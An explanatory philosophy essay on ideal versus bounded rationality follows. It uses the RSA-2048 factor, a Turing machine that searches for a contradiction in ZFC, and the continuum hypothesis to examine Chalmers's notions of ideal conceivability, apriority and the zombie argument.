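# Ideal and bounded rationality as standards for what can be known a priori or conceived

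## Two standards of rationality and three test cases

Philosophers use two standards for what reasoning can establish. The ideal standard is that of an ideal reasoner, who has no contingent limits on time, memory, attention or inferential skill. The bounded standard is that of a bounded agent, who has limited time, memory or computing power. A mathematician with a laptop and a year to work is a bounded agent, and so is the laptop itself. The two standards agree on easy questions, since both kinds of reasoner can tell that 7 is prime. They differ on a sentence such as "the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3".

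RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of an encryption company, published it as a challenge without disclosing the primes. Here, "the factor statement" means the sentence about the smaller prime. RSA-2048 ends in 7, and two primes of this size can have a product ending in 7 only if one ends in 1 and the other in 7, or one in 3 and the other in 9. Simple arithmetic therefore shows only that the smaller prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

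No public factorisation had turned up as of late November 2026. The largest numbers in the series with published factors had 270 digits. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a draft web page that tracks claims about broken encryption, listed no published factoring method from any laboratory and no real-size key shown to be broken. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported no practical attack on systems in use. These sources are weak evidence that no one has published the factors. Someone may yet do so, in which case the example would need a longer number but would not otherwise change.

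Either the factor statement or its negation is necessarily false, and arithmetic alone can rule out the false one. Dividing RSA-2048 by 2, 3, 4 and so on would find its smaller prime factor in finitely many steps, though far more than any computer could take. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that factors that are hard to find are easy to check. Anyone given the right prime could confirm it with one division. An ideal reasoner does all the dividing and finds only one of the two sentences conceivable, while everyone else, for now, finds both conceivable.

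### Necessary, a priori, conceivable

A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise. For example, it is necessary that 7 is prime, but not that Paris is the capital of France, since the French could have chosen Lyon.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, counts a sentence as a priori if it "can be known with justification independent of experience". "7 is prime" meets this definition, because anyone can work it out by trying the smaller divisors, but "It rained yesterday" does not. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to know the sentence, and this causes most of the trouble.

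The standard example of a necessary truth that is not a priori is "water is H2O", which goes back to the work of Saul Kripke. Chemists discovered this by experiment, and reasoning alone could not have established it. Yet on Kripke's view it is necessary. If the lakes on some imagined planet hold a different clear, drinkable liquid, that liquid is a substitute for water, and water itself is still H2O. Unlimited reasoning power would not help someone who lacks the experimental evidence. The factor statement, however, already contains all the information needed to settle it, and only the computation is missing. The contrast between ideal and bounded reasoners therefore matters for truths like this one, which reasoning alone might reach.

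A hypothesis is conceivable, roughly, if a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. "There is a flying pig" is conceivable and "2 + 2 = 5" is not. Chalmers gives both examples in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, where he distinguishes two kinds of conceivability. A hypothesis is prima facie conceivable for a thinker if that thinker, after some consideration, has not ruled it out by a priori reasoning. It is ideally conceivable if even ideal rational reflection cannot rule it out a priori. The factor statement and its negation are both prima facie conceivable for every human being, but exactly one of them is ideally conceivable.

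A sentence is a logical consequence of others if its truth follows from theirs by logic alone, as "Socrates is mortal" follows from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". Logical omniscience is knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient agent who knew the usual axioms of arithmetic and had seen the digits of RSA-2048 would also know the last digit of its smaller prime factor. In standard formal models of knowledge, every agent is logically omniscient because of how the models work.

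### A machine that looks for a contradiction

The factor statement is hard only because the work is long. Other questions would still be hard with more time, and the clearest example involves a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* gives an example of a rule: on reading a 0, write a 1, move one step right and go to rule C. One special rule stops the machine, but some machines never reach it and run forever, in the simplest case by cycling through a few rules. The number of states (roughly, rows in the table) measures how complicated the program is.

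ZFC, the standard set theory, consists of the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and the axiom of choice. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from it. A proof in ZFC is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a machine can do it, and a machine can therefore also generate every possible proof, one after another, without end.

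A machine that does this can be built to halt only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It halts if the axioms contradict one another, and otherwise it runs forever. The halting statement is the claim that this machine never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a reference page that relies in part on discoverers' own reports, lists a machine of this sort with 215 states, dated 21 October 2026. (It searches proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but this makes no difference here because ZF can prove that a machine never halts whenever ZFC can.) The first explicit machine that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove to run forever had 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson presented it in 2016 in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, and it relied on a combinatorial statement about graphs instead of a direct search for contradictions. A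 table of 215 rows fits on a few sheets of paper, so the halting statement is very concrete.

ZFC does not settle whether this machine halts. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and the statement that the machine never halts is equivalent to the statement that ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine never halts. To refute that statement, ZFC would have to prove that the machine halts. If the machine in fact runs forever, that conclusion would be false, so if ZFC proves only truths, it cannot refute the statement either. Mathematicians say that a statement is independent of a theory, or undecidable in it, when the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

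bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a different machine that makes it easier to see how a statement can be true and yet have no proof. The machine searches the proofs of a theory that proves only truths, and it halts if it finds a proof that the machine itself never halts. If it found one, it would halt, and the theory would have proved something false, which is impossible. So the machine never halts, and the theory contains no proof of that fact.

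The halting statement also shows that being ideal differs from being logically omniscient. An agent who knew the axioms of ZFC and all their logical consequences would know the right answer about RSA-2048. The agent would not know the halting statement on that basis, because it is not one of those consequences. Whether an ideal reasoner could know it in some other way is a further question.

### The continuum hypothesis

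The third test case is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if their members can pair off with none left over. By this measure there are as many even numbers as whole numbers (1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, and so on). Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers, all the points on a continuous line, outnumber the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.

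Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent. The continuum hypothesis is therefore undecidable in ZFC, like the halting statement. But if the halting statement is undecidable in ZFC, it must be true. If the contradiction-searching machine did halt, it would do so after some definite number of steps, and writing out the run would give a proof in ZFC that it halts. This argument gives no independent reason to believe the halting statement, because the proof that it is undecidable assumes that ZFC is consistent, which is equivalent to the halting statement. No finite calculation could show that the continuum hypothesis is false, and its undecidability in ZFC leaves open whether it is true. Some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that it has a truth value at all,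 but hardly anyone has that doubt about whether a given machine eventually stops.

### Four ways of being out of reach

People say of all three statements that we "cannot" know whether they are true. They mean different things by it.

A question is infeasible for an agent if it is decidable in principle, but deciding it would take more time or memory than the agent has. The factor statement is currently infeasible for everyone, and this is the only sense in which it is out of reach. Whether a question is infeasible depends on the agent and the date. RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the same series, had no published factorisation until September 2026.

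A statement that is undecidable from one list of axioms may be decidable from a longer one. Some set theorists add axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist, and from suitable axioms of this kind they can prove that ZFC is consistent, which settles the halting statement. But a machine can also be built to search for contradictions in the stronger theory. BusyBeaverWiki lists one with 493 states for ZFC plus an axiom about subtle cardinals. Each extension therefore leaves a new halting question open, and the reasoner has to trust a new axiom each time.

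The difficulty with the halting statement comes from what its machine searches for, not from the words "never halts". Yedidia and Aaronson also designed a machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how the primes are distributed, is false. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, and independent mathematicians then confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. On that account, someone has now established that this second machine never halts.

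A class of yes-or-no questions is algorithmically undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, the class of all questions of the form "does this machine ever halt?", is algorithmically undecidable. But any single yes-or-no question has an algorithm that answers it correctly, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So the halting statement is not itself algorithmically undecidable, though it belongs to a class that is.

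Turing's result that no algorithm solves the halting problem implies that ZFC must leave some machines undecided. If ZFC contained a correct proof of whether each machine halts, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing proofs until it reached one about the machine in question. The same goes for any other theory that proves only truths and whose axioms a computer can list. Researchers have tried to find out how small the undecided machines can be, using the busy beaver function BB(n), the longest run of any n-state machine that eventually halts. As *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains, a method for computing BB(n) would solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine still running after more than BB(n) steps will never halt. BusyBeaverWiki gives a range from 6 to 215 for the smallest n at which ZF fails to settle the value of BB(n), and Aaronson has conjectured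 that the true figure is at most 20.

A statement is absolutely undecidable if it is true or false but no possible a priori reasoning settles it, whatever axioms the reasoner might come to see as justified. This is much the strongest of the four conditions, and the only one that would prevent an ideal reasoner from settling the statement. There is no generally accepted example. The continuum hypothesis is a natural candidate, but it does not qualify if some new axiom that decides it turns out to be justified, or if it has no truth value. The halting statement is a less likely candidate, since most mathematicians already believe that ZFC is consistent and think they have reasons for believing it. It is harder to say whether those reasons amount to a priori knowledge.

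The three statements are out of reach for different reasoners, and much of philosophy depends on whose abilities determine what can be known or conceived. Chalmers, for example, argues that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is conceivable, that what is conceivable is (with some refinements) possible, and that materialism about the mind is therefore false. If "conceivable" meant prima facie conceivable, the step to possibility would fail, because the factor statement and its negation are both prima facie conceivable but only one of them is possible. Chalmers therefore bases the argument on ideal conceivability. But the people who judge whether such a world is ideally conceivable are bounded agents, so they have to estimate what a reasoner quite unlike them would find.

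## How ideal conceivability and ideal a priori knowledge are defined

Like the factor statement, Goldbach's conjecture is a counterexample to the step from prima facie conceivability to possibility, and it is the one philosophers usually cite. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample cannot rule out either the conjecture or its negation, although one of them is impossible.

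A hypothesis can survive scrutiny because the person examining it is slow, forgetful or short of time. An ideal standard rules out that explanation. Philosophers have defined the standard in two main ways.

### Two definitions

In *Possibility and Conceivability* (1998), Peter Menzies based his account of ideal conceivability on how people already correct one another. If a student claims to conceive of a largest prime number, the teacher concludes that the student has missed something, not that there might be such a number. Menzies held that people discount an act of conceiving when they can trace it to a cognitive limitation. He defined an ideal conceiver as a subject with none of the limitations that this practice recognises, and held that something is possible if and only if an ideal conceiver could conceive it. *Ideal Conceivers, the Nature of Modality and the Response-Dependent Account*,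 a later discussion, classes this as an anti-realist theory. The theory defines possibility by the reaction of a suitable subject in suitable conditions, much as one might define "red" by how things look to people with normal sight in daylight.

In 2002 Chalmers gave a different definition, on which a hypothesis is ideally conceivable if some possible subject could find it prima facie conceivable with a justification that no better reasoning could defeat. He did so because an ideal reasoner may be impossible. For every possible reasoner there may be a better one, just as for every whole number there is a larger one. A definition in terms of what the best reasoner would find would then refer to nobody. Chalmers's definition would still work, because it requires only one subject, perhaps of quite modest reasoning ability, with a justification that no better reasoner could defeat.

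The factor statement shows how limited the subject's abilities can be. Suppose a stranger hands someone a slip of paper with the smaller prime on it, which has about 300 digits if the two primes are of similar length. One long division, of roughly 100,000 single-digit multiplications, confirms that the number is a factor, and a standard test confirms that it is prime. The slip gives the subject a hint, but the justification comes from the arithmetic, and better reasoning will not overturn correct arithmetic. If the prime ends in 7, for example, the subject has ruled out that it ends in 3, so its ending in 3 was never ideally conceivable for anyone. Menzies's ideal conceiver reaches the same conclusion without the slip, by trying every divisor.

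Chalmers does not say what good reasoning is or which limits count as cognitive limitations. He expects any list to be open-ended and incomplete, and he relies on an intuitive grasp of when one piece of reasoning defeats another. In his defence, the ordinary concept of knowledge depends on the same grasp, since most philosophers would deny that a person knows something if better reasoning would defeat their justification for believing it. But the lack of a list matters more here, because his definition covers reasoners nobody has encountered.

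Idealising deals with only one of the two standard kinds of counterexample. The other kind consists of sentences such as "water is not H2O", which on Kripke's view are impossible although reasoning alone cannot rule them out. Chalmers handles these cases by defending the principle that ideal conceivability entails primary possibility, rather than possibility in Kripke's sense. A sentence is primarily possible if there is a possible world such that, if we learned that our own world was like it, we should accept the sentence. "Water is not H2O" meets this condition because there is a possible world whose lakes hold some other clear, drinkable liquid. The refinement makes no difference for mathematical statements, since a false one is false in every world, whether we consider that world as our own or as an alternative to it.

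### Keeping possibility out of the definition

Chalmers adds the condition that "better reasoning" must not be defined, even in part, as reasoning that is more accurate about what is possible. If it were, the best reasoning would by definition approve only possible hypotheses, and "whatever is ideally conceivable is possible" would amount to "whatever is possible is possible", which is true but uninformative. To find out whether a world physically like ours but without consciousness is ideally conceivable, one would first have to find out whether it is possible, which was the original question.

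People must therefore be able to recognise better reasoning by other signs, such as fewer slips or more cases checked. The factor statement easily meets this requirement, because one needs no opinion about possible worlds to see that dividing RSA-2048 by its smaller prime is better reasoning than staring at its digits. Menzies's definition is at greater risk of circularity, because people discount an act of conceiving when they think it misrepresents what is possible. The definition avoids circularity only if people can identify the limitation at fault, such as a lapse of memory, without first deciding that the verdict is wrong.

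In *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, Mizrahi and Morrow imagine intelligent beings whose sense of possibility is distorted in a specific way, as a stroke can distort perception. Even after ideal reflection, these beings judge that a particular object could have been made of a different substance when it could not. Mizrahi and Morrow argue that if such beings are conceivable, conceivability is not conclusive evidence of possibility. A defender of the principle that conceivability entails possibility might answer that the beings only think they are conceiving. Mizrahi and Morrow reply that this makes the principle a tautology, since nothing would then count as conceived unless it was possible.

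They are right about that answer, but the defender can give a better one by asking what mistake the beings have made. If the beings have overlooked an a priori consideration, their reflection was not ideal, and better reasoning would correct them. If they don't know what the object is made of, their mistake is empirical, like ignorance about water. The objection succeeds only if they have made an error that neither better reasoning nor knowledge of the object's chemistry would reveal.

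Mizrahi and Morrow do propose a source of such errors in a second argument. There might be brute metaphysical laws that exclude certain worlds even though those worlds contain no contradiction and don't conflict with any discovery. Their example is a perfect deity who exists necessarily and whose nature determines every event, so that no other course of events is possible. Chalmers denies that such a deity is ideally conceivable. He thinks it is a priori, though not obvious, that conceivability entails possibility, so an ideal reasoner would rule out any brute law that made something conceivable impossible. This reply is only as strong as his a priori argument for that entailment, which he has presented as a sketch.

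Allen and Cumpa add in *The Necessity of Conceivability* that the link has to be necessary. If it were only contingent, even an ideal reasoner could go wrong, and nothing about possibility would follow from what that reasoner conceived.

### What counts as a priori for a limited thinker

Chalmers counts a truth as a priori if some being could know it without relying on experience, even if that being is less limited than we are. The truth is then a priori for us as well. A belief is not a priori if better reasoning would defeat its only justification.

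Donaldson (2014), in *Constructing the World*, a review of Chalmers's 2012 book of the same name, explains that the "can" in "can be known a priori" sets aside all contingent cognitive shortcomings. A sentence might be a priori for someone because it has an infinitely long proof, even though no mortal could read it to the end. Chalmers also doesn't require certainty, and he uses the term "conclusively a priori" for truths that a subject could know with certainty in this idealized way.

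By this standard, either the statement about RSA-2048's factors or its negation, whichever is true, is already a priori for everyone, including people who will never hear of the number. Settling the question takes only a finite computation, which is far less than the standard permits. Allowing infinite proofs is a much bigger step, and it is disputed whether they would let an ideal reasoner settle every mathematical question.

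The two idealisations are the same, because in the simplest sense of "conceivable", a hypothesis is ideally conceivable exactly when its negation is not a priori. A critic who finds ideal conceivability too remote from human thought therefore has the same objection to apriority. The critic could tie apriority to what people can actually work out, but then what is a priori would depend on the state of computing. For example, the last digit of the smaller factor of RSA-260 would have become a priori around September 2026. Most philosophers would say instead that someone then came to know a truth that had been a priori all along.

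### Failing to rule out, and managing to imagine

In the simplest sense, which Chalmers calls negative conceivability, a hypothesis is conceivable when a priori reasoning does not rule it out. Positive conceivability is more demanding, because the thinker must coherently imagine a situation in which the hypothesis is true. Both kinds come in prima facie and ideal versions. For ideal positive conceivability, it must be possible to fill in any missing detail without a contradiction appearing, and ideal reflection must confirm that the hypothesis holds in the imagined situation.

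Trying to imagine that the smaller factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3 fails the second requirement. One can picture a mathematician announcing it, but mathematicians make mistakes, so the scene gives evidence for the statement without settling whether it is true. Adding detail to the scene does not help, because the last digit of a prime does not depend on what happens in it. At present, the statement and its negation are negatively conceivable for everyone and positively conceivable for no one, except in the superficial sense of picturing the announcement. Someone who had done the division could take any situation as one in which the true statement holds.

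The philosopher José Benardete's puzzle fails the first requirement. A man is alive just before noon. One grim reaper will kill him at 1:00 if he is still alive then, a second at 12:30, a third at 12:15, and so on without end, each halving the time since noon. Nothing else can kill him. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and the whole series apparently is too. But the man cannot be alive at any moment after noon, because infinitely many reapers would already have acted. No reaper can have killed him either, because he would first have had to survive the next one in the series, who acts earlier.

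A minute's thought shows that the reaper story is incoherent. Cases that survive long reflection before proving incoherent are rarer, and Chalmers's best example is Gottlob Frege's theory of sets. Frege had good a priori reasons for his assumptions, and they withstood considerable scrutiny until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Because such cases are rare, Chalmers concludes that positive conceivability that has survived serious reflection is an extremely good but imperfect guide to possibility.

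The distinction yields a weaker version of the principle, that ideal positive conceivability entails primary possibility, and a stronger version, that ideal negative conceivability does. Chalmers thinks the weaker version is almost certainly true and the stronger very likely true. The two versions could differ only over hypotheses that ideal reasoning cannot rule out and that nobody could coherently imagine. He calls this class of hypotheses the twilight zone, and it may be empty. The factor statement does not belong to it, because ideal reasoning rules out either the statement or its negation.

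Truths that even a complete description of the world leaves open could produce cases in the twilight zone. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody could find it out. If they are right, no reasoning can rule out that a man with a borderline number of hairs is bald, or that he is not. Yet we would imagine the same head in both cases and only describe it differently. The two descriptions cannot both be possible, so a case like this would refute the stronger version of the principle but not the weaker one. Moral truths that no non-moral facts settle would have the same effect, as would mathematical truths that no possible reasoner could know. Chalmers's usual response is that the supposed truth is either knowable after all or not determinately true.

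The other kind of case involves the hypothesis that the world has features nobody could ever conceive. No conceivable situation could illustrate this hypothesis, but it is hard to see how reasoning alone could refute it. Such a case would not necessarily count against either version, since the hypothesis may well be possible. Chalmers is reasonably confident that there are no cases of the baldness kind, but unsure whether there are any of this kind.

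### Ideal reasoning applied to every truth

In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers applies the ideal standard to truths of all kinds. As Donaldson sets it out, a collection of truths is an a priori scrutability base if, for every truth S, the conditional "if all of these are true, then S" is a priori. The collection of all truths meets this condition trivially, so Chalmers looks for a compact one. His candidate, PQTI, consists of the physical truths (P), the truths about what conscious experience is like (Q), a statement that nothing has been left out (T), and truths about which person and time are one's own (I). His thesis is that an ideal reasoner given PQTI could work out every other truth without further evidence.

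To make this plausible, Chalmers imagines a device called the Cosmoscope, which stores all of PQTI and presents it in usable form. It can zoom in on any region of space and time, reproduce any experience, and simulate what would have happened otherwise. A reasonably intelligent person could use it to find out who Jack the Ripper was. But this person might also rely on ordinary background knowledge, in which case the conditional from PQTI to the answer would not be a priori. Chalmers answers this worry with an argument he calls frontloading.

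Donaldson gives the example of Aurel, who knows from maps and testimony that there is an opera house in Sydney. Call his total evidence E. Aurel could suspend judgement about E, suppose that E is true, infer that there is an opera house in Sydney, and then drop the supposition. He would still believe "if E, then there is an opera house in Sydney", but E would no longer be his evidence for that belief. Since E was all the evidence he had, the conditional is a priori. In the same way, any background knowledge that a user of the Cosmoscope brings can move into the "if" part of the conditional. If PQTI already implies that knowledge, it is redundant there, and one can delete it.

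The deletion is the weak point because, as Heck (2018) notes in *The Frontloading Argument*, the background knowledge might involve the same concepts as the conclusion. Suppose people can infer moral truths from non-moral facts only with the help of moral beliefs they already hold. Frontloading then gives a conditional with moral beliefs in its "if" part, and an opponent can accept it while denying that PQTI alone implies any moral truth. To exclude this, Chalmers assumes that everything knowable is knowable from introspection and from perceiving basic qualities such as shape and colour. Heck argues that this assumption, with a few others that Chalmers also needs, already implies the thesis, so frontloading adds nothing. If so, the thesis may still be true, but the general argument for it is no stronger than the assumption about basic evidence.

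Heck also worries more broadly that idealisations this extreme may shed no light on how human beings think. The factor statement gives this worry some support. Its true version follows a priori from PQTI, but only because it is a priori anyway, as is "2 + 2 = 4". An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from either sentence, though a code-breaker would learn something valuable from the first. The Cosmoscope does not close the gap between ideal and bounded rationality either, because its specification includes a supercomputer that performs "any necessary calculations", which is the ability bounded reasoners lack. Without the supercomputer, a user could still zoom in on the computer that generated RSA-2048 and read off the primes, but that would be looking them up, not calculating them. Scrutability is a thesis about what the basic facts settle, and it does not imply that anyone could extract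 the answers.

### The standard at work in the zombie argument

A zombie, in philosophy, is a creature physically identical to a conscious being but without consciousness. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe and Q the truth that someone is conscious. Chalmers argues in four steps:

1. "P and not Q" is ideally conceivable.
2. If it is ideally conceivable, it is primarily possible.
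3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is possible in the ordinary sense or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is possible in the ordinary sense, materialism is false.

It follows that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true. Russellian monism is the view that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that consciousness depends on what matter is in itself. The third step leaves this possibility open because the conceived world might share only the structure of our physics, with something else playing the role of mass, as another liquid might play the role of water. Chalmers accepts that the argument cannot rule out Russellian monism.

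A materialist can attack the first step by saying that zombies are like the false member of the factor pair, prima facie conceivable but incoherent on ideal reflection. Chalmers replies that a hidden contradiction would require an a priori derivation of consciousness from physical facts. Physical concepts all describe structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change, so the derivation would need an analysis of consciousness in the same terms. The only remotely tenable candidate defines consciousness by its function in thought and behaviour. He thinks there are good reasons to reject that definition, and without it no amount of further computation would produce the derivation. He also notes that the argument does not need full zombies, since a physical duplicate who sees a very slightly different shade at the edge of the visual field would be enough.

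With this answer, the zombie case differs from the factor statement. We know what a refutation of the false factor claim would look like and why nobody has one, so our failure to find one is no evidence that the claim is coherent. For zombies, Chalmers offers a reason to think that no refutation exists. But that reason depends on a contested view about the concept of consciousness, and a materialist who accepts the functional definition can reject it without appealing to ideal reasoners.

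### Whether a limited thinker can apply it

Some critics say that arguments from ideal conceivability have no force because we cannot tell what is ideally conceivable. Chalmers replies that we often can, and that the idealisation is easy to apply in practice. For example, he says, we know that "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable, that "someone exists" is, and that even an ideal reasoner could not establish a priori that there is a table in this room.

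Of his examples, "0 = 1" is easy to judge because it has a short refutation, and "Someone exists" is easy because it is true and no sound reasoning refutes a truth. The factor statement is partly easy, since anyone can see that exactly one of the pair is ideally conceivable, but nobody can currently say which. The zombie hypothesis has no short refutation, and it is supposed to be false of our world, so we can't show that it is ideally conceivable by pointing to its truth. Calling it ideally conceivable is a claim about all the reasoning that anyone could ever do.

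Dantas (2017), in *Ideal Reasoners Don't Believe in Zombies*, turns this into a formal objection. He models ideal reflection as a reasoner who starts with no information and believes all and only the truths of a suitable logic. To follow the conceivability principle, the reasoner must believe "possibly A" whenever "not A" is not among those truths. Dantas then shows that no such reasoner is finite. If one were, a computer could list its beliefs. For any sentence A, the list would eventually include either A, if A is a logical truth, or "possibly not A", if it is not. The computer could then decide whether any given sentence is a logical truth by waiting to see which of the two appears. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, even for the ordinary logic of "all" and "some".

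A finite reasoner can revise its beliefs. Dantas describes one that works in stages and holds only finitely many beliefs at each. If it has not derived "not A", it provisionally believes "possibly A", and it withdraws that belief if it later derives "not A". A belief is stable if the reasoner holds it at every stage from some point on. Formally, if K1, K2, K3 and so on are the sets of beliefs at successive stages, a sentence is stable when there is a number i such that the sentence belongs to Kj for every j ≥ i. This makes Chalmers's "undefeatable by better reasoning" precise. The stable beliefs can be exactly the right ones, but the reasoner may never be able to tell that a belief is stable. Dantas concludes that not having refuted zombies is at most a fallible reason to think them possible, and that the zombie argument is therefore inconclusive.

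Given the digits of RSA-2048, this reasoner would at first believe both that the number's smaller prime factor possibly ends in 3 and that it possibly does not. It would try one divisor after another until it found that factor, then permanently drop one of the two beliefs. It would know that it had finished, because the search has a last step. In general, a search for a logical contradiction is not guaranteed to end, and nobody has described a search for contradictions in the idea of a zombie that would be.

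Dantas's result bears more on the first step of the zombie argument than on the second. A belief that the reasoner holds at some stage may not be stable, so it is weak ground for claiming that something is ideally conceivable. Ideal conceivability may still entail possibility without exception, even though every human judgement about what is ideally conceivable is open to revision. Chalmers can accept this because he claims only that there is very good reason to think zombies are ideally conceivable.

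Dantas also claims that a finite ideal reasoner would reject zombies. It would infer from the physical facts that certain brain states usually accompany consciousness, and hence that someone is probably conscious. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that the physical truths fix a priori how often consciousness accompanies a brain state, which a dualist denies, and that a hypothesis is ruled out once its probability falls below one half.

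He is more persuasive when he asks why an unlimited reasoner should be a model for limited ones. A reasoner that could make inferences instantly could solve any problem whose answers can be checked by guessing at random until a guess worked. It could factor RSA-2048 that way, but a number theorist would learn nothing from this.

Limited thinkers can sometimes prove that a certain kind of reasoning could never reach a given conclusion. Gödel proved that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and he didn't have to inspect infinitely many proofs, because ZFC has fixed axioms and rules. "Better reasoning" has no fixed axioms or rules, and Chalmers declines to specify any, so nobody can prove in the same way that better reasoning will never find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

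## Whether an ideal reasoner could settle every mathematical question

A false mathematical statement is necessarily false, so ideal conceivability is a sure guide to possibility in mathematics only if ideal reasoning can rule out every false statement. An ideal reasoner could easily settle the statement about RSA-2048 with a finite calculation. The halting statement and the continuum hypothesis are harder, and one argument from the theory of computation is meant to show that an ideal reasoner would fail to rule out some false statements.

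### The ideal conceiver as a Turing machine

Martínez, in *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, starts from a worry of Kripke's. An ideal reasoner should be able to add any two numbers, however large, but nobody can tell what a person would say about enormous numbers if their brain were stuffed with extra matter. Martínez replies that we can describe an ideal adder without mentioning brains, as a Turing machine with an addition program and as much tape as it needs. Given three numbers m, n and o, the machine adds m and n and prints a 1 if the result differs from o. The 1 stands for finding an a priori contradiction in "m plus n is o". The machine provably prints a 1 for every false sum and for no true one, so any sum it fails to rule out is possible.

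He then applies the same model to claims of the form "program P, given input i, eventually halts". An ideal conceiver should print a 1 for every false claim of this form and for no true one, but no Turing machine can do that. Suppose a Turing machine C could. One could then find out whether any program halts on a given input by running it alongside C. If the program halts, one would see it stop. If it never halts, C would eventually print a 1. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

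It follows that if a machine C never rules out a true claim that a program halts, there is also a false claim of this kind that C never rules out, even with unlimited time and tape. For example, C might rule out such a claim by printing a 1 whenever it finds a proof in ZFC that the program never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC runs forever, but this C never rules out that it halts. Martínez concludes that if ideal conceivers are Turing machines, some impossible claims are ideally negatively conceivable.

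### Machines that finish infinitely many steps

An ideal conceiver might be more powerful than an ordinary computer. Turing described a machine with an oracle, a component that answers questions no Turing machine can answer, such as whether any given program halts. Martínez rejects this model because an oracle is defined only as giving the right answers, and nobody explains how it reaches them. This breaks what Martínez calls the independence requirement, Chalmers's rule that better reasoning must not be defined as reasoning that is more accurate about what is possible. One can imagine a series of oracles, each solving the halting problem for machines equipped with the one before, but each has the same defect.

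Other imaginary machines meet the requirement, since their descriptions say how they work:

- An infinite-time Turing machine carries out steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then continues with step ω, the first step after all the finite ones. At that point a cell whose content has settled keeps it, and a cell that has switched between 0 and 1 without end gets a 1. Then come steps ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.
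- An accelerating Turing machine does each step in half the time of the step before. If the first takes one second, infinitely many take two seconds in total.
- An infinitely parallel machine runs infinitely many Turing machines at once and combines their outputs.

All three can determine whether an ordinary program halts. An accelerating machine could settle the halting statement by writing a 0 in a reserved cell, simulating the 215-state machine, and changing the 0 to a 1 if the simulation stops. After two seconds the cell would contain the answer.

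However, each kind of machine has its own halting problem. No infinite-time machine can determine, for every infinite-time program, whether it halts, and the same is true of the accelerating and parallel machines. Martínez quotes the mathematician Joel David Hamkins, who holds that every notion of computation has a corresponding halting problem. A more powerful conceiver therefore rules out more falsehoods, but not all of them.

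Finally, Martínez considers the proposal that ideal conceivers have a perfect creativity that no algorithm can capture. He doubts that anyone can describe this creativity except as an unbeatable talent for proving truths and refuting falsehoods, and that description would again violate the independence requirement. He concludes only that if ideal conceivers are machines of any of these kinds, ideal negative conceivability does not entail possibility. Anyone who thinks they are something else needs to explain what they are.

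### One reasoner for each statement

Turing's theorem shows that no single machine answers every halting question. But Chalmers's definition applies to each statement separately, requiring only that some possible subject could have a justification that no better reasoning would defeat. Different statements may need different subjects, which Turing's theorem does not rule out.

Martínez answers this objection in a footnote. One machine could print 1 for every question, and another could print 0. If each halting claim is assigned to whichever machine is right about it, every claim has a conceiver that judges it correctly, but only because whoever assigns the claims already knows the answers. If this were enough, the principle that ideal conceivability entails possibility would be empty. Martínez adds that no way of assigning conceivers to claims can solve the halting problem while respecting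 the independence requirement.

He is right about the two machines. Neither has any justification for what it prints, so neither is an ideal conceiver by Chalmers's definition. But his general claim requires more than Chalmers needs. Chalmers needs only possible reasoners with good reasons of their own, not a method for assigning them to statements. Suppose that for every program that runs forever, some possible mathematician has a priori grounds for axioms that prove it runs forever. Then for each false halting claim, some possible mathematician could rule it out, even though no computer could list the claims together with the right mathematicians.

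The infinite machines also partly support Chalmers's view. If an infinite-time program halts, it takes no more steps, by Cantor's measure, than there are whole numbers. A reasoner who could work through a longer series of steps could therefore settle every halting question about infinite-time programs. The description of this reasoner specifies only how long it works, not whether its answers are correct, so it meets the independence requirement. The reasoner would have its own halting problem, which a still longer-lived reasoner could settle. Chalmers framed his definition for this situation, in which every reasoner might have a superior.

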